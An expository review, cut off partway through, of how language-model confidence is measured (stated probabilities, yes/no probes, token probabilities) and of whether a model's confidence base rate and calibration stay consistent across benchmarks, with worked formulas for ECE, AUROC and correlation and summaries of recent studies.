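# Consistency of language model confidence and calibration across benchmarks

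## Confidence base rates, calibration and the question of consistency

Users can ask a large language model how sure it is of an answer, and models differ a good deal in the confidence they report. On the same questions, one model may claim to know nearly all the answers while another claims to know half. Developers use these reports to send a question to the most confident model, to let a model decline to answer when its confidence is low, or to give more confident models more weight in a vote. If one model reports higher confidence than the rest whatever the subject, such a system will favour it for no good reason.

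A model that is overconfident about trivia could be cautious about mathematics, so overconfidence isn't necessarily consistent across subjects. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) found a median correlation of about 0.5 between models' confidence levels on different tests, and interpreted it as consistent with "a model-level policy" that training could reshape. Evaluating that interpretation requires some background, because "confidence" refers to several different measurements and a correlation detects only some kinds of consistency.

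### Items, and ways of asking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers, and an item is one of those questions. For example, an item in SciQ is a science question with four options, and an item in SciCode is a function to write, with code that must pass a set of tests. The measures below require a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each item.

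The verdict usually comes with the benchmark. The confidence score is the awkward part, and researchers get it in three main ways.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models answer multiple-choice items and state how likely each option was to be correct. If a model's probabilities did not add up to 1, they divided each by the total. The model's confidence on an item is the resulting probability for its favourite option. For example, a model that stated 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 would have a confidence of 0.5.

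A cruder method is to ask the model for a yes or no. Moran and Whiting did this with 20 models, using two probes. The prospective probe, given before any attempt, asks, "Do you think you can answer this question correctly without any additional information?" For the counterfactual probe, given afterwards, they tell the model that it answered correctly with extra material in view (such as a Wikipedia passage or the multiple-choice options) and ask whether it could have done so without that material. This second question only makes sense for items the model got right, so the two probes cover different sets of items, and the counterfactual set varies by model.

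The third way uses the model's token probabilities instead of asking it how confident it is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that answers would not score lower just for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a hybrid called p(true), in which the model first answers, a second prompt asks whether the answer is true, and the researcher measures the probability of "true" relative to "false".

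Token probabilities are at least as sensitive to context as stated confidence, though they look more objective. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed, across five open models and four datasets, and changed only the text before it. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also requested a probability. The score fell below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, but exceeded it in all 20 with the original prompt. Michael and colleagues found a related problem with models that reason in writing before answering: once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token C is close to certain, so its probability is little evidence of whether C is right.

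A confidence figure is hard to interpret without knowing which probe produced it, and comparing two benchmarks with different probes mixes the effect of the benchmark with the effect of the probe.

### The measures

Take a benchmark of $N$ items. Let $c_i$ be a model's confidence on item $i$, between 0 and 1, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Let $z_i$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

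$$\text{base rate}=\bar c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i \qquad \text{accuracy}=\bar z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i \qquad \text{overconfidence}=\bar c-\bar z$$

The confidence base rate is the share of items on which the model answers yes, or the mean of its stated probabilities. Unlike overconfidence, it does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. A negative overconfidence value means underconfidence.

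In the study by Michael and colleagues, two models, both since superseded, had very different confidence base rates despite nearly equal skill on LifeEval. In this test, models guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with a mean confidence of 79.8%, making it overconfident by about 27 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with a mean confidence of 53.4%, making it underconfident by less than half a point.

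Overconfidence is a difference of averages, so a model that claims too much on some items and too little on others can come out at zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) closes that loophole. It sorts the items into $M$ bins by confidence (often ten bins of width 0.1), compares the share of right answers in each bin with the mean confidence there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items $n_m$:

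$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Gaps of opposite sign do not cancel in ECE as they do in overconfidence, so ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of overconfidence. A model with an ECE of zero is calibrated in the usual sense, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7, and likewise for every other bin.

Discrimination is a separate property: whether confidence is higher on the items a model gets right than on those it gets wrong. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often you win. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

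$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[c_i^{+}>c_j^{-}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[c_i^{+}=c_j^{-}]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. The half point for ties looks like a technicality, and some papers print the formula without it, among them *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025). But ties are common with stated probabilities: on LifeEval, 91.4% of the figures from the non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%.

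The Brier score, finally, is the mean of $(c_i-z_i)^2$. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

### Ten items, two models

Here are two invented models on the same ten items. Both get items 1 to 7 right and items 8 to 10 wrong.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on items 1–7 (right) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Confidence on items 8–10 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Base rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
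| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Model 2 has a base rate of (7 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.35) / 10 = 0.70, the same as Model 1. Its ECE is 0.7 × |1 − 0.85| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.35| = 0.21, because all its answers with 0.85 confidence are right and all those with 0.35 confidence are wrong. Model 1 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Discarding Model 2's answers with confidence below 0.5 would leave only the seven right answers, even though the model is poorly calibrated.

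Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the example of Model 1, which always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, to show that calibration is a property of a population of answers. They also point out that a model's AUROC doesn't change if it inflates every confidence by the same amount. The confidence base rate can therefore change without affecting discrimination.

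With a different probe, in which each model answers yes whenever its probability is above one half, Model 1 answers yes ten times and Model 2 seven times. Their base rates are then 1.00 and 0.70, although the models have not changed. The yes-rate and the mean stated probability are both legitimate base rates, but two models can have the same value for one and very different values for the other.

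Real data come close to both halves of the example. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three confidence signals with statistically indistinguishable ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043. But one of them, a consensus measure taken from the model's behaviour, had more than double the resolution of verbalised confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. The ECEs are only roughly comparable, because each signal's pooled ECE comes from a somewhat different set of questions.

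*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could guess which of several answers a teenager had written. A model's stated confidence was a better indicator of which model it was than of whether it was right. Mean confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 out of 100 across the models, while confidence correlated positively and significantly with being right only for Claude Fable 5, at only 0.12.

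Terminology also varies between papers. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for what most other papers call discrimination, and they mention the frequency sense but don't adopt it. Steyvers and Peters call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". A finding that models are "poorly calibrated" can therefore refer to either column of the table, depending on how the paper uses the term.

### Consistency as a correlation

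Cross-benchmark consistency is a property of a group of models. Give each model $k$ a base rate $x_k$ on one benchmark and $y_k$ on another. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation over the $K$ models:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar x)(y_k-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\bar y)^2}}$$

The unit here is the model. A thousand items per benchmark make each base rate more precise, but four models still give four points. In this invented case the figures are yes-rates:

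| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 2, all lowered by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

On Benchmark 1 the models deviate from the mean by 0.25, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.25, and on Benchmark 2 by 0.10, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.10. The products of these deviations sum to 0.065, and the squared deviations sum to 0.13 on Benchmark 1 and 0.065 on Benchmark 2. So r = 0.065 / √(0.13 × 0.065) = 0.71.

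No model keeps its rank, even though 0.71 sounds high. A and B swap the top two places, and C and D swap the bottom two. The value is still 0.71 because A and B remain more confident than C and D.

The last column shows the same benchmark after a change, perhaps to harder questions, that makes every model less likely to answer yes. Subtracting a constant $d$ from every rate also subtracts $d$ from the mean, so each deviation stays the same, $(y_k-d)-(\bar y-d)=y_k-\bar y$, and r is still 0.71. But the models now behave very differently on the two benchmarks. Model A answers yes to 90% of the items on one and 40% on the other, and the average distance between a model's two rates has grown from 0.125 to 0.35.

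Pearson's r therefore measures relative consistency, meaning whether the models that are more confident than others on one benchmark are also more confident on another. Measuring absolute consistency, meaning whether a model's own base rate stays the same, requires something like that average distance. Shrinking the gaps between models proportionally also leaves r unchanged. Rates of 0.61, 0.615, 0.585 and 0.59 on Benchmark 2 would again give 0.71, even though the models would hardly differ there.

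A model can be consistent in either of these ways without being consistently calibrated. If it answers yes to 70% of items on every benchmark, it is underconfident by 0.10 where it gets 80% right and overconfident by 0.20 where it gets 50% right. A milder version of this, in which confidence falls with difficulty but by less than accuracy does, produces the hard-easy effect. *LADDER* (2026) compared confidence with scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and BFCL (use of software tools). Of the 16 models with usable confidence data, 12 were overconfident on at least one of the three and underconfident on another. The paper acknowledges that some of this may come from how it scored the tasks and extracted the confidence.

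### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Confidence is a trait of the model" runs together three statements:

- Models keep their order of confidence from one benchmark to another.
- They do so because of something general inside each model, which acts on confidence whatever the task.
- An intervention on a model, by training or prompting, can shift its confidence on every benchmark at once.

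Correlating base rates directly tests only the claim that models keep the same order of confidence across benchmarks, and it requires at least two benchmarks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* calls confidence "a per-model trait" because confidence differs widely between models, but that result comes from one task. On another task, the same six models might differ just as widely but in a different order.

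A stable order doesn't establish a general cause, because there are more ordinary explanations. Suppose that models A to D are exactly as accurate as their yes-rates imply. Overconfidence is then zero for every model on both benchmarks, but r is still 0.71 because only ability has carried over. To show a general cause, a study would have to control for accuracy or find the cause in the model's internal computations. When they wrote their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) knew of no work on whether models assess themselves through a single global mechanism or separate processes for each domain.

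The claim about intervention depends less on the other two than it appears to. Training could lower a model's confidence on every benchmark even if that confidence originally had a different source on each one, and a general disposition might not change under any prompt. Moran and Whiting call their correlation consistent with a policy that training could change, but they did not retrain any models.

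Work on fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) comes closer to a direct test. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models improved in calibration and discrimination on subjects outside their training, but transfer to other kinds of self-assessment was less consistent. These results concern the quality of confidence judgements, which could improve without any change in a model's base rate. A direct test would train or prompt a model on one benchmark, then use the same probe to compare its base rates on the others before and after.

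## The case that confidence is a trait of the model

Without that direct test, the strongest case for a trait rests on indirect evidence. Models that answer yes more readily than others on one benchmark also do so on another. Skill doesn't seem to explain this, since the more confident models are not clearly more accurate. Models also largely agree about which factual questions are hard, so more and less confident models may differ only in the level of difficulty at which they stop claiming they can answer. If training sets that level, it could apply in any subject.

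Most of this comes from a single study, so its design matters.

### Twenty models and six benchmarks

Moran and Whiting collected data between February and April 2026 on 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. For five of the six benchmarks, they divided each item into a question and optional help, such as a passage or a worked solution. In the prospective probe, they told the models that the help existed but didn't show it.

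| Benchmark | Task | Withheld help | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer a factual question | Wikipedia passage | 1,000 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer an exam question from one of 14 subjects | Ten answer options | 1,000 |
| LegalBench | Decide whether a contract excerpt contains a certain kind of clause | None | 1,000 |
| MathBench | Solve a competition problem | Worked solution, minus the answer | 500 |
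| OmniMath | Solve an olympiad problem | Worked solution, minus the answer | 1,000 |
| SciCode | Write a scientific function | Background facts and formulae | 421 |

"MathBench" is the paper's name for MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. LegalBench has only the prospective probe, because a question about a contract makes no sense without the contract.

Removing the passages from SQuAD turned it from a reading test into a memory test. *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of the project from Pareto AI, where both authors work, argues that SQuAD is old enough that the models almost certainly saw it in training, but that developers are unlikely to have trained them to be calibrated on it. On this reasoning, a model that can't judge its own recall on SQuAD will probably judge itself poorly on harder work too.

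Moran and Whiting asked for a yes or no instead of a probability so they could compare models. Some companies don't release token probabilities, and models from different providers use numerical scales differently, so 80% from one may not mean the same as 80% from another. They also used the same wording for every model. If a phrase makes every model more likely to say yes by the same amount, its effect cancels out when models are compared, but it doesn't cancel out if the phrase affects some models more than others.

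Each model answered each item once at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that such an answer may reflect only a marginal preference. A model that gives yes a 55% probability on every item would have a base rate of 1.00, and one that gives it a 45% probability would have a base rate of 0.00. The procedure can therefore exaggerate small differences between models.

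### Confident models stay confident

The consistency result is a by-product of Moran and Whiting's study of whether models have knowledge of their own particular abilities, in which they treated base rates as a nuisance to control for. They put the yes-rates in columns, one for each combination of benchmark and probe, and standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of +1 means one standard deviation more confident than the average model, whether the average model says yes to 40% of the items or to 90%. Standardising makes a model's scores from different columns comparable and leaves every correlation unchanged.

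If confidence is a trait, each model's scores should be similar. They mostly are, since a model's own scores vary little compared with the differences between models, and the median correlation between pairs of columns is about 0.5. That median is based on only five columns, three from MathBench and two from SQuAD, so four of the ten pairs compare columns from the same benchmark.

The models also cluster by developer, with Google's Gemini models consistently the most confident. Moran and Whiting call them the most overconfident, but the scores are based only on yes-rates, which don't measure accuracy. The clustering fits the trait view, since models from one company are likely to have similar training. But Moran and Whiting identified it by looking at a chart and don't report testing whether it could be due to chance.

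The obvious rival explanation is ability. Strong models might simply be right to be confident on both benchmarks. Pareto AI plotted average confidence against average accuracy for 19 models on SQuAD and found almost no relationship, with a slope of 0.097 and a p-value of 0.5. If ability were the only link between the base rates on two benchmarks, the correlation between them would be a product:

$$r_{\text{base rates}}=r(\text{confidence}_1,\text{ability}_1)\times r(\text{ability}_1,\text{ability}_2)\times r(\text{ability}_2,\text{confidence}_2)$$

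With 19 models, a p-value of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 between confidence and accuracy. If that correlation were the same on MathBench, ability could produce a correlation of at most 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.03 between the base rates, far below 0.5.

This argument is good but not conclusive, because 19 models is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.6, and if both correlations were 0.6, ability could contribute as much as 0.36. Moran and Whiting write that confidence correlates poorly with performance in general, but they give only scatter plots, without coefficients, for the individual benchmarks.

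### One scale of difficulty, many thresholds

Moran and Whiting explain the differences in base rate with a simple threshold model. All the language models place items on roughly the same scale from easy to hard, but each has its own threshold, and answers yes to items below it and no to items above. Two teachers would disagree in the same way if they ranked essays identically but set different pass marks.

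In symbols, let $d_i$ be the difficulty of item $i$ on the shared scale, and let $e_{ki}$ be whatever is peculiar to model $k$'s impression of that item. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. The model combines them into a perceived difficulty $u_{ki}$ and compares this with its threshold $t_k$:

$$u_{ki}=a_k\,d_i+\sqrt{1-a_k^2}\;e_{ki},\qquad \text{yes if } u_{ki}<t_k$$

The loading $a_k$ measures how closely the model follows the shared scale, with 1 meaning exactly and 0 meaning not at all. Since $u_{ki}$ is also standard normal, the model's base rate is $\Phi(t_k)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of 0 gives a base rate of 50%, and a threshold of 0.84 gives 80%. The threshold alone determines how often the model answers yes, and it doesn't affect which items are hard for the model.

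This implies, testably, that disagreements should be one-sided. Suppose Model A answers yes to 80 of 100 items and Model B to 50. If both follow the shared scale exactly, B never answers yes where A answers no, whereas if their judgements are unrelated, B does so on about 10 items.

| | Shared scale | Unrelated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 50 | 40 |
| Only A yes | 30 | 40 |
| Only B yes | 0 | 10 |
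| Both no | 20 | 10 |
| Pearson correlation of the answers | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 1 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation in the shared-scale column is only 0.5, although the two models rank the items identically. It can't reach 1, because the models say yes at different rates. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between the perceived difficulties behind the answers. For two models with yes-rates $p_j$ and $p_k$, it is the value of $\rho$ that solves

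$$P(\text{both yes})=\Phi_2\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_j),\,\Phi^{-1}(p_k);\,\rho\bigr)$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ both fall below the given thresholds. The yes-rates fix the thresholds, so $\rho$ is the only unknown. When both yes-rates are one half, the solution is $\rho=\sin\bigl(2\pi(P-\tfrac14)\bigr)$. If two such models both say yes to a third of the items, $\rho=\sin(\pi/6)=0.5$, while the Pearson correlation of their answers is 0.33.

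### Testing for a single scale

If the threshold model is right, the tetrachoric correlation between models $j$ and $k$ is the product of their loadings, $a_ja_k$, and one scale accounts for all the agreement between models. To check this, Moran and Whiting computed the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue, divided by the number of models, is the share of the variation in perceived difficulty that lies along one of a set of uncorrelated axes, ordered from largest share to smallest. For example, if 20 models all correlated with one another at 0.5, the first axis would account for (1 + 19 × 0.5) / 20 = 52.5% of the variation, and the other 19 would account for 2.5% each.

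Chance alone would make some eigenvalues larger than others. To find out how large, Moran and Whiting shuffled each model's answers across the items, which keeps the model's yes-rate but destroys any agreement about which items are hard. They recomputed the eigenvalues after each of 100 shuffles. An eigenvalue counted as real only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled values at the same rank. The prospective probe gave these results:

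| Benchmark | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.55 | 0.29 | 1.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.17 | 2.81 |
| SciCode | 0.37 | 0.18 | 2.03 |
| LegalBench | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| OmniMath | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.70 |
| MathBench | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.15 |

SQuAD is the clearest case for a single scale, with a first eigenvalue far above any in the shuffled data. MMLU-Pro has a similar pattern with a smaller first eigenvalue. LegalBench fits a single scale much less well. Its first two eigenvalues are nearly equal and both exceed the shuffled values, which looks more like two scales than one.

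SQuAD's second axis accounts for 29% of the variance, much more than a single scale should leave. Moran and Whiting attribute much of this to models with extreme yes-rates. If a model answers yes to nearly everything, its answers provide little information about which questions are hard for it, so its correlations with other models are noisy and its estimated loading is too low. The second axis captures the missing variation. If this explanation is right, loadings should peak for models that answer yes about half the time and fall on both sides in a parabola. The loadings follow this pattern, with a quadratic curve explaining between 63% and 95% of their variance on SQuAD, MMLU-Pro and LegalBench. Pareto AI reports 95% for SQuAD and loadings above 0.9 for models near the middle.

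Pareto AI also found the second axis in shuffled SQuAD data, where no real second scale could exist. This would be the best evidence that the axis is an artefact, but the axis accounts for roughly 25% of the variation in the shuffled data according to the text and about 2% according to a figure caption. Only the larger number would explain what appears in the real data.

### Mathematics and code

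The threshold model fails on the other three benchmarks, although this isn't obvious from the table. SciCode and OmniMath have first eigenvalues as large as LegalBench's, but they also have sizeable negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue here is an amount of variance, which can't be negative, so the estimated correlations can't all come from one set of normal variables. On MathBench, the first axis accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and the other eigenvalues are close to those from the shuffled data. Moran and Whiting treat the factor analysis of all three benchmarks as exploratory.

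Part of the trouble on MathBench is that some models don't answer the probe as intended. The expected answer is a brief explanation followed by a yes or no. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning often used the explanation to try to solve the problem, then reported whether they had succeeded. Their yes depends on how the attempt went, so it may not reflect a general sense of how hard the problem looks.

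This is a problem for the trait view because the proposed explanation doesn't fit MathBench, which contributes the most evidence of consistency: three of the five columns behind the correlation of 0.5.

### A shallow sense of difficulty

Even on factual questions, the shared scale matches real difficulty only loosely. Moran and Whiting ran the same factor analysis on right and wrong answers, then scored each item's position on the main axis of confidence and on the main axis of performance. On SQuAD the two scores correlated at 0.59, but the correlation fell to 0.23 when they kept only the contested items, where between 10% and 90% of the models were right and between 10% and 90% claimed to be able to answer. On MMLU-Pro it fell from 0.38 to 0.19, and on LegalBench it was close to zero with or without this filter.

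Some of the fall is a statistical effect, since removing the extremes of two variables usually lowers their correlation. But Moran and Whiting conclude that the models' judgments are accurate mainly for very easy and very hard items, and otherwise depend on surface cues such as length and vocabulary.

Oddly, this helps the case for a trait. If models were judging their own competence, a high base rate would mostly indicate a capable model. But if they share a rough impression of difficulty that has little to do with their individual abilities, there is less reason to expect a model's threshold to depend on its ability, and the threshold could more easily be a habit.

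### From a threshold to a policy

Moran and Whiting ran the factor analysis separately on each benchmark, so it supports a shared scale within SQuAD and another within MMLU-Pro. It can't show that a model with a high threshold on SQuAD also has a high one on MMLU-Pro. Pareto AI's experiment in steering the confidence of another model, Mistral-7B, has the same limitation because it used only SQuAD.

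The correlation of base rates is the only part of the study that addresses this. To see what it would mean for a trait, split the threshold of model $k$ on benchmark $b$ into parts:

$$t_{kb}=m_b+g_k+s_{kb}$$

Here $m_b$ is how far the benchmark raises or lowers every model's threshold, $g_k$ is the part that the model carries everywhere, and $s_{kb}$ is peculiar to that model on that benchmark. If the peculiar parts are independent of everything else and equally variable on two benchmarks, the correlation of thresholds between them is

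$$r=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 then means that $\sigma_g^2=\sigma_s^2$, so half of the variance between models is general and half is specific to the benchmark. This split is approximate because Moran and Whiting don't fit this equation to their data, and they correlate yes-rates instead of thresholds. But even on a reading that favours the trait view, the benchmark accounts for as much of the variance as the model's general tendency. The general part also includes other differences between models that persist across benchmarks, such as ability.

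Moran and Whiting offer a reason to think that training shapes the general part. Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model gets a reward whenever its answer passes an automatic check. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better even when $p$ is tiny.

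A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs $c$, the expected reward for answering is $p-(1-p)c$, which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50%, and with a penalty of 4, only when that chance exceeds 80%. In this simple case, the reward scheme sets a threshold that would apply to any subject. Moran and Whiting cite several training methods that include uncertainty in the reward, and they describe the consistency of base rates as "consistent with confidence expression being a model-level policy reshapable by such interventions".

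That is much weaker than showing that such a policy exists. The reward argument explains why models in general might claim too much, but not why some claim more than others. To explain that difference, Moran and Whiting would need to compare models with known differences in their rewards. The argument also doesn't connect the reward to the probe. The reward depends on the answer to a task, while the probe calls for a prediction about whether the answer will be right, so a model could learn to attempt every task without learning to predict success on every task. The correlation would also be the same if the general part came from pre-training or from a broad readiness to say yes to any question. The proposed interventions might do little to change either.

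### Evidence from other studies

Other researchers have also found that confidence can be largely unrelated to skill. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. They generated the questions automatically so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The models are now of historical interest, but the comparison is striking:

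| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| o1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The model o1 was right about twice as often as GPT-3.5 but only one percentage point more confident. Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-4o in accuracy but was eight points less confident. So something other than ability was determining the models' average confidence.

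The same table is a problem for the trait view, though. Four of the five models are within a point of each other, so this looks more like a habit of language models in general than a trait that distinguishes them. A slight change in the questions could reorder the models, and a correlation across benchmarks would depend heavily on the one outlier. Confidence was also related to accuracy within each model. For GPT-4o, a drop of 10 points in stated confidence went with a drop of about 26 points in accuracy.

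Differences between models were much larger in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the October 2026 study of author age, which tested GPT-4o and five newer models. Its means, standard deviations and sample sizes imply that about 60% of the variance in stated confidence lies between models. Within any one model, correctness accounts for at most 7% of the variance. Three of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. With no information about where the texts came from, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%.

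But the design makes this result likely. The study used the same three short texts throughout, so there was little to make a model's confidence vary from one trial to the next. In a benchmark with a thousand different questions, differences between the questions would be more likely to affect confidence. The study also covers only one task.

Comparing the study with Moran and Whiting's gives a rough check on whether models in the same family have similar confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro again had the highest mean confidence, at 88.3, though DeepSeek V4 was only 0.3 points behind. OpenAI's models fit the idea badly. GPT-4o averaged 84.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which came about two years later, averaged 62.4, the lowest of the six. The study suggests that OpenAI may have deliberately trained for better calibration. If so, that would support the claim that training can change a model's confidence, and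 would be evidence against a fixed family trait. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the newer one was also far more accurate on the task.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing there would be a second stage. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it or to say "I don't know". Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each set of ratings, one for predicting whether the model would commit and one for predicting whether it was right.

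The first was higher by 0.16 on average across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, which covered eight models and four benchmarks. Token probabilities had no such gap after adjustment for calibration.

The gap alone proves little, because if a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold, its confidence will predict commitment better than correctness, even if that confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of being right. To account for this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without written reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. On two benchmarks, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to contain a component that relates to commitment and not to evidence, at least if token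 probabilities capture most of the model's information about the answer. Kumaran stresses that stated confidence still carries some information about correctness, and the experiments don't identify what in training produces the other component.

The trait could plausibly be a general tendency to commit to an answer, because that tendency could differ between models of equal skill. It would also fit Michael and colleagues' finding that difficulty affects confidence less than it affects accuracy. But Kumaran compared answers within each model, and AUROC doesn't depend on a model's average confidence, so these results don't explain why one model is more confident on average than another.

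## The case that confidence depends on the task and the question format

The opposing view is that a model's average confidence on a benchmark depends mostly on the task and the question format. A model can have very high confidence in its answers to trivia questions and low confidence in its estimates of a stranger's age at death, so calling it "a confident model" means little without naming the task.

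Differences between tasks count against the idea that confidence is a stable trait of a model only when a task affects some models more than others and so changes their ranking. A task that affects every model equally leaves the ranking intact.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models, five of them reasoning models, under the same conditions. They kept only the questions to which all 11 models gave a usable reply, which cut one set of logic problems from 230 to 86.

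Overall, they report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Their per-model tables give lower averages, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is still nine points. It varies a lot between question sets, as these means over the 11 models show:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Solve logic problems from a law school entrance test | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25 |
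| HaluEval | Judge whether a supplied answer is right | 52.1 | 68.9 | +17 |
| BoolQ | Answer true-or-false trivia | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guess a person's age at death | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7 |
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Answer questions about a passage | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12 |

The models were overconfident on the hard logic problems and underconfident on the easy science and reading questions. They were slightly more confident about the logic problems than about the reading questions, although they got only 59% of the logic problems right and 94% of the reading questions.

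The LSAT-AR average combines two very different groups of models. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved 95% to 97% of the 86 problems and showed little or no overconfidence. The other seven solved 37% on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence.

HaluEval differs from the other sets in format as well as content. The prompt presents an answer as one the model has already given, and the model estimates the probability that it is correct. About half the answers are deliberately false. Overconfidence here means that the model too readily accepts answers it didn't write, which may have little to do with how it judges its own answers.

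### LifeEval

Comparing different question sets can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because logic problems differ from science questions in many other ways. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to avoid this problem. Each question gives only an American's sex and an age they have reached, and asks for a guess of their age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Widening this margin makes the question easier and changes almost nothing else.

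They also avoided the luck involved in scoring a guess against a single death. Using official US life tables, they calculated the true probability that a guess $\hat y$ falls within $r$ years for people of sex $s$ who have reached age $a$:

$$p(\hat y,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r} q_i(s)\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

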